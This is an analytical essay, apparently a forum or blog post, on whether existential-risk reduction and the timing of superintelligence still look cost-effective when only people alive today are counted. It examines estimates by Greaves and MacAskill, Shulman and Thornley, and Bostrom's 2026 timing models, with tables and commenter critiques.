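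Several readers of Nanda's post replied that donors and job-seekers need a good plan for reducing a problem, however serious it is. One of them noted that people in the field disagree about whether most safety research lowers the risk at all. Another, counting seven generations, calculated that saving a life costs $1,780 if $100 billion reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the eight billion people now alive raises the cost to $12,500, the same figure that Greaves and MacAskill's inputs give. Someone else thought $10 billion would be enough for the same reduction, which lowers the cost to $1,250.

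A few months later, another forum post, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared several causes by their cost per life saved, counting only current lives. It estimated $375 for AI safety, the equivalent of $450 for animal welfare, and $4,500 for bednets. The post concluded that the causes were roughly comparable, and that putting existential risk well ahead of the others may require counting future people.

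The table puts these estimates in the same units. The costs are for saving the life of someone alive today, anywhere in the world.

| Inputs | Fall in risk per $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 1.2 × 10^-7 | $1 million |
| Lewis, without ranges | 10^-6 | $130,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 2.5 × 10^-6 | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points | 1.25 × 10^-5 | $16,000 |
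| Greaves and MacAskill | 10^-5 | $12,500 |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, AI | about 3 × 10^-4 | $375 |

The highest cost is almost 3,000 times the lowest, and only the last row is cheaper than bednets, at $4,000. Some variation is reasonable because the rows cover different dangers and different kinds of spending, but most of it comes from guesses about what the spending would achieve. Dropping the estimate of future lives removes one speculative number from the argument but makes the result much more sensitive to these guesses.

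### Advocates who kept counting future people

MacAskill replied in a long comment under Alexander's post. He agreed that catastrophic risks would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he preferred to promote weak longtermism, which treats future generations as a key priority, because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed.

He warned that people who promote a means instead of their actual goal can lose control of the result. If you care about animals but persuade someone to eat less meat for her health, she may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals. People who join the field out of fear for their lives may leave it if AI progress slows. They may also ignore other ways in which the long-term future could go badly, such as an AI that obeys its makers and makes a poor set of values permanent. MacAskill thought that a large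 share of the future's expected value could be lost in this way.

He was also less sure than Alexander about which pitch works better. In message tests by Rethink Priorities, the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. When the researchers asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. Public opinion may have changed since 2022, so this evidence is weaker now.

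MacAskill has since moved further from arguments about survival. His 2025 essay series *Better Futures* argues for improving the future people will have if they survive, as well as making survival more likely. *Essays on Longtermism*, published the same year, reprints his paper with Greaves, which argues for counting future lives. Shulman and Thornley do not rely on those lives in their chapter of that volume, but they address much of it to longtermists and advise them on what to ask of governments.

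### Whether two moral views should recommend the same work

Lewis thought we should be suspicious if reducing existential risk turned out to be the most cost-effective cause on a person-affecting view. Such a view values different things from one that counts future people, so it would be a lucky coincidence if the cause that does most for trillions of future people also did most for the people alive today. An advocate who already favours AI safety for the sake of the future has an obvious motive to find that it is best on a person-affecting view too.

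Both views should agree that lowering the risk of extinction is good, because extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations. The claim that lowering it is *best* on both views is suspicious. Lewis's own result suggests that the answer isn't rigged, since he estimated the person-affecting value of reducing existential risk and found that the same benefit costs many times more than it does through the best health charities.

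Alexander thinks that longtermism and concern only for people alive today rarely recommend different things in practice. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 present lives, and that the best health charities could save as many for $30 million. He doubts that longtermists would ever pay that much for such a small reduction, because $30 million could probably buy a much larger one. But $30 million is the break-even cost, equivalent to a reduction of 3 in 100,000 per $1 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, the same one-in-a-million reduction costs $100 million, so the two views do recommend different things.

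Shulman and Thornley give a better reason to expect agreement. The world spends so little on preventing catastrophes that the cheapest measures are still available, and many of them would protect both people alive today and future generations. They admit that the two views still differ on several points. A longtermist would pay for refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, though these would save very few people now alive. She would also move money away from preventing nuclear war, which Ord considers 50 times as likely to happen as to permanently end humanity's prospects.

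*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* points out that counting only the present generation reverses Parfit's verdict on the two nuclear wars, because killing 99% of people does nearly all the harm of killing everyone. Nanda accepts this. He told a reader that he would be happy if his approach led people to prevent pandemics that would kill billions without permanently derailing civilisation, though he guessed that such work might be 3 to 30 times less efficient for a longtermist than work on the worst disasters.

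The disagreement could be sharper for AI, because present people also stand to gain from it. MacAskill worried that people who hear how much AI could do for their own generation, and think the danger is small, will want to build it faster. Economic models support this worry. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. In the model, people who are not very averse to risk should accept a 33% chance of death. More cautious people should accept at most 2%, or about 25% if the AI also halves death rates from disease. A longtermist who counted 10^14 future lives would consider any of these risks far too high.

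Both views favour AI safety research if the risk is at least a few per cent and the research works reasonably well, but they can disagree about almost everything else, including how fast to build AI.

### How much less present lives can justify

Even if both views justify the same projects, they justify spending different amounts on them. A government that counted 10^14 future lives and valued each at $7 million should be willing to pay $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output, to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Shulman and Thornley call this problem overshooting. They imagine a government that pays researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, builds sealed underground colonies, cuts pensions, medical care and parks to pay for it all, and soon gets voted out.

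They argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that also counted future lives, because the returns to spending fall steeply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. One measure would halve the first chance, and another would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but the second one adopted would cut it by only a quarter of a point. So the measures that fail the cost-benefit test would achieve less once the government had paid for those that pass.

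This shows how returns could diminish, but not that they fall fast enough. In Jones's model, with the units corrected and his baseline risk of 1%, society should spend nothing if only living people count. If we add one future generation the size of today's population, and value each new life at twice what an average adult has left, it should spend about 5% of GDP a year. With 10^14 future lives, it should spend about 84% of GDP every year for a decade, which would remove nearly all of the avoidable risk. A cost-benefit policy that counts only living people would therefore achieve none of the reduction that the longtermist wants in this model.

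The gap is smaller if the first measures are cheap and effective, as Shulman and Thornley believe, but it would widen as spending grew. In a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one reader guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but that returns will be 10 to 100 times lower once the field has spent tens of billions. If saving a present life through AI safety costs $375 now, it would then cost between $3,750 and $37,500. A donor who counts only present people should probably switch to bednets somewhere in that range. A longtermist who counts 10^14 lives would still pay at most $3 per life, so she would keep funding AI safety.

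Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermists could close part of the gap by persuading the public. People already pay to protect wilderness they will never visit, and a government can include such moral commitments in its cost-benefit analysis. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Some evidence suggests that people are open to this. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that humanity narrowly survives. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they assumed that future life would be much better than life today.

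But Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not lobby for more than their fellow citizens are willing to pay for, even in private and even after governments have funded every measure that passes the test. They argue that longtermists should respect other people's preferences, and that the public would have good reason to distrust a movement that was waiting for the chance to impose heavier costs. This is a large concession from anyone who accepts the original arithmetic. If that restraint left existential risk just 0.01 percentage points higher than it could have been, the expected loss would be ten billion of the 10^14 future lives, more than the number of people alive today.

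## What counting only present people implies for the timing of AI

If advanced AI is delayed, some people alive today will die while they wait for it. Those deaths matter much more to someone who counts only present people than to a longtermist, who can almost ignore them when deciding how long to delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long present people should wait for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to become safer. His answer is often a few years at most, even when the danger is great.

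The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of existing people. It is limited to what Bostrom calls "mundane" considerations, which leaves out aliens, simulations, infinite value and the moral status of digital minds. It doesn't cover what would be best all things considered. In a preamble to the LessWrong version, Bostrom writes that he had planned a second analysis, of the timing that would minimise existential risk, but set it aside and may never write it.

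### Forty years or 1,400

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

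(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate m, people live another 1/m years on average. Launching is therefore worth (1 − x) × q1/m1, and never launching is worth q0/m0. The launch is better when

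x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it fails to stop ageing, the limit drops to 33%, or to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the 97% model would also justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could have 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level, and it leaves out fairness and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as life gets longer. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from letting technology advance. That seems right, but then life expectancy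 alone can't settle whether to launch, even for someone who cares only about existing people.

### How long to wait

A more realistic choice is when to launch, because safety research may lower the risk over time. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than the chance that a person who would have survived the launch dies during that year. (The year of ordinary life that people get while waiting makes a small difference too.) In Bostrom's timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

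(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. People who face a 50% risk today should then wait 9.4 years for it to fall to 19%, and launch.

The table shows how long they should wait for different starting risks and rates of progress.

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
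|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress means that a short wait is enough. The longest waits come in between, when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. (Bostrom's own table has a misprint for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. It gives 14.3 years, but a commenter who rebuilt the model found that it should be about 31.4.)

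These waits are probably too short, even for people who accept the rest of the model. Bostrom gets his 40 years by assuming that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. The rate is lower because most people are far from old age. If we use 0.8% in the same formula, with research removing 10% of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, they should wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The 11-year figure is slightly too high because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

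Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year, which makes 1,400 years worth about 33 and the 40 years without superintelligence worth about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. He also assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good, which favours an earlier launch. Finally, he counts extra years for less as life gets longer. With a typical value from health economics, a life ten times as long is worth about 5.5 times as much. This table adds the adjustments one at a time, assuming research removes 10% of the risk each year.

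| Model | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also count for less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

None of these adjustments changes the wait by more than a few years. Even in the last row, if the risk starts at 50% or 80%, people launch when there is still about a 21% chance that everyone will die.

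The average also hides a conflict between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has almost no chance of dying while she waits, and her death rate is already the one Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. Launching this year instead of next would therefore not lengthen her life on average, though she might still want a better life sooner. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with a 6% chance of dying each year should launch at any risk below 36%.

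Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom thinks this would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone could object that a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, so the young should get more weight, which would favour a longer wait. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth extending today because it often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds were willing to trade at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

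### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's most detailed models split the wait into two parts. The first lasts until someone can build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (he doesn't distinguish it sharply from superintelligence). The second is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. He thinks progress will slow later, once they have solved the easier problems.

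In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI arrives, the yearly rate jumps to 70% for about four months, falls to 25% for the next year, and then drops back to 5%. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, which lasts as long as the period of fast progress.

If people can also speed up the development of AGI, the best policy in the model is to skip the five years entirely, pause for the same 1.3 years and then launch. On these figures, this brings superintelligence five years sooner but raises the extinction risk at launch from 20% to 26%.

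Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on people being willing to stop at the right moment, when they will have a very powerful system and competitors close behind. He adds that safety tests would help only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

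He thinks the least troublesome pause would be one in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead to take extra precautions. It would need no new regulator and would end by itself when a competitor caught up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. Government bans could last longer, but he lists many ways they might backfire, such as moving research to military projects or less cooperative countries, letting computing power build up for a sudden jump later, or becoming permanent. A commenter replied that most of these describe pauses that fail, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms.

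### Fifteen months or ten million years

In 2003, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. The same method gives a very different answer if only existing people count. In both cases

acceptable delay = Δp ÷ share of the total value lost per year of delay

If the future lasts about a billion years and future people count as much as present ones, a year of delay loses about a billionth of the total, so a 0.01 reduction in existential risk justifies a delay of up to 0.01 ÷ 10^-9, or 10 million years. If only existing people count, a year of delay loses about 0.8% of their lives, so the same reduction justifies a delay of up to 0.01 ÷ 0.008, or 1.25 years.

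The 15-month figure generously assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that people who die during the delay would lose as much as people killed in a catastrophe. The second assumption is roughly true if both groups would otherwise have lived for centuries, but not if superintelligence adds only a few years. In that case, most people who die during the delay are old and lose little, while a catastrophe takes decades from the average person, so a longer delay is justified. The calculation also leaves out other dangers during the delay and assumes that the launch would probably succeed. If we use Bostrom's 2.5% death rate instead of the real one, the acceptable delay falls to about five months.

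The two counts can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy. Suppose a ten-year pause would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. On the longtermist calculation, that reduction would justify 50 million years of delay, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. If only existing people count, it would justify about six years, so the pause is too long.

### Children, consent and humanity's survival

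The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He accepts that a superintelligence with the right goals could probably extend life radically. But he complains that Bostrom can present a case for rushing ahead and then, if challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one about future generations for later.

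Bostrom had answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, that it might still form part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often work out the consequences of one position at a time. This is a fair defence of the models but a weaker defence of the paper's conclusion, where he states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy and offers a slogan for practical use, even though he says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

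Häggström also notes that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in the model even at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research achieves nothing. But he is right that few people would accept anything like the risks in these tables. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he is dismayed that Bostrom never mentions consent. When a commenter objected that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants, Bostrom replied that one can analyse a choice without saying who should make it. Still, most people could not refuse a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

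Several commenters argued that existing people care about their children's happiness and humanity's survival as well as the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but pointed out that people also love their parents, who have less time left. In the paper he guesses that these two effects roughly cancel. He left the wish for humanity to survive for the analysis he hasn't written.

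That omission matters because the wish belongs to people alive today. One commenter compared ignoring it to a sociopath's outlook. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is far from being indifferent to extinction. Both are probably right, and even a modest concern for the future would change the results.

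Another commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. This would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk from 19% to about 6%. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case where waiting makes the launch safer.

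### A long life as a large number

The figure of 1,400 years is large and speculative, even though the arguments from present lives were meant to work without astronomical estimates. A commenter said it looked arbitrary, and that Bostrom could have picked a million or a billion years and got "launch immediately" in almost every case. Bostrom admitted that he chose it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point, but replied that his later models, with discounting and diminishing value, would still recommend waiting in many cases even if people could live for a billion years.

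This is also true of his first timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, replacing a 1,400-year life with a billion-year one shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. People who die while waiting and people who die in a failed launch lose the same long life, so its exact length hardly affects when to launch. But the length matters a great deal in the choice between launching now and never launching, where a billion-year life would justify any risk below 99.999996%.

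The figure of 1,400 years follows from a known death rate if ageing ends and everyone benefits. But superintelligence might not be able to stop ageing, or might stop it only for a few people. One commenter suggested that the treatment might reach only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. If each lived 1,400 years, average life expectancy worldwide would rise by less than five hours. Another commenter feared that a powerful few might use the technology to keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. Bostrom's models include extinction and success, but not this kind of outcome.

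Suppose a successful launch has only a 1% chance of ending ageing for everyone, and people otherwise still have 40 years left. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years instead of 1,400. Launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below 25%. In the timing model, people who face a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 13 years.

If we keep the 1% chance of ending ageing but suppose that people would then live for a billion years, their life expectancy is 10 million years, and the wait falls from 13 years to five months. Bostrom's 2003 exception, for people who might live to see space settled, also combined a 1% chance with a very long life. So a large enough number can still make up for a small probability, even if it is the length of one life instead of the number of people who will live.

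A 3% discount rate prevents this, because it makes a billion years worth only slightly more than 1,400. If launching now has a 1% chance of ending ageing and doesn't otherwise improve people's lives, it is better than never launching only if the risk is below about 0.8%, whichever lifespan we assume. The diminishing value of extra years isn't enough by itself, since under Bostrom's formula the value of a life still grows without limit as the life gets longer. A person who discounts years of her own life isn't treating later generations unfairly, but it is hard to say why she should care so much less about a happy year in the next century than about one now.

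Other ways of extending life would also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom writes that if we became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live that long. Commenters complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though it would greatly change his results. He replied, without giving a number, that longevity research has been slow so far and that a war or pandemic could destroy civilisation while people waited. But he agreed that if people could be made safe individually and collectively, even someone who counts only existing people should favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.
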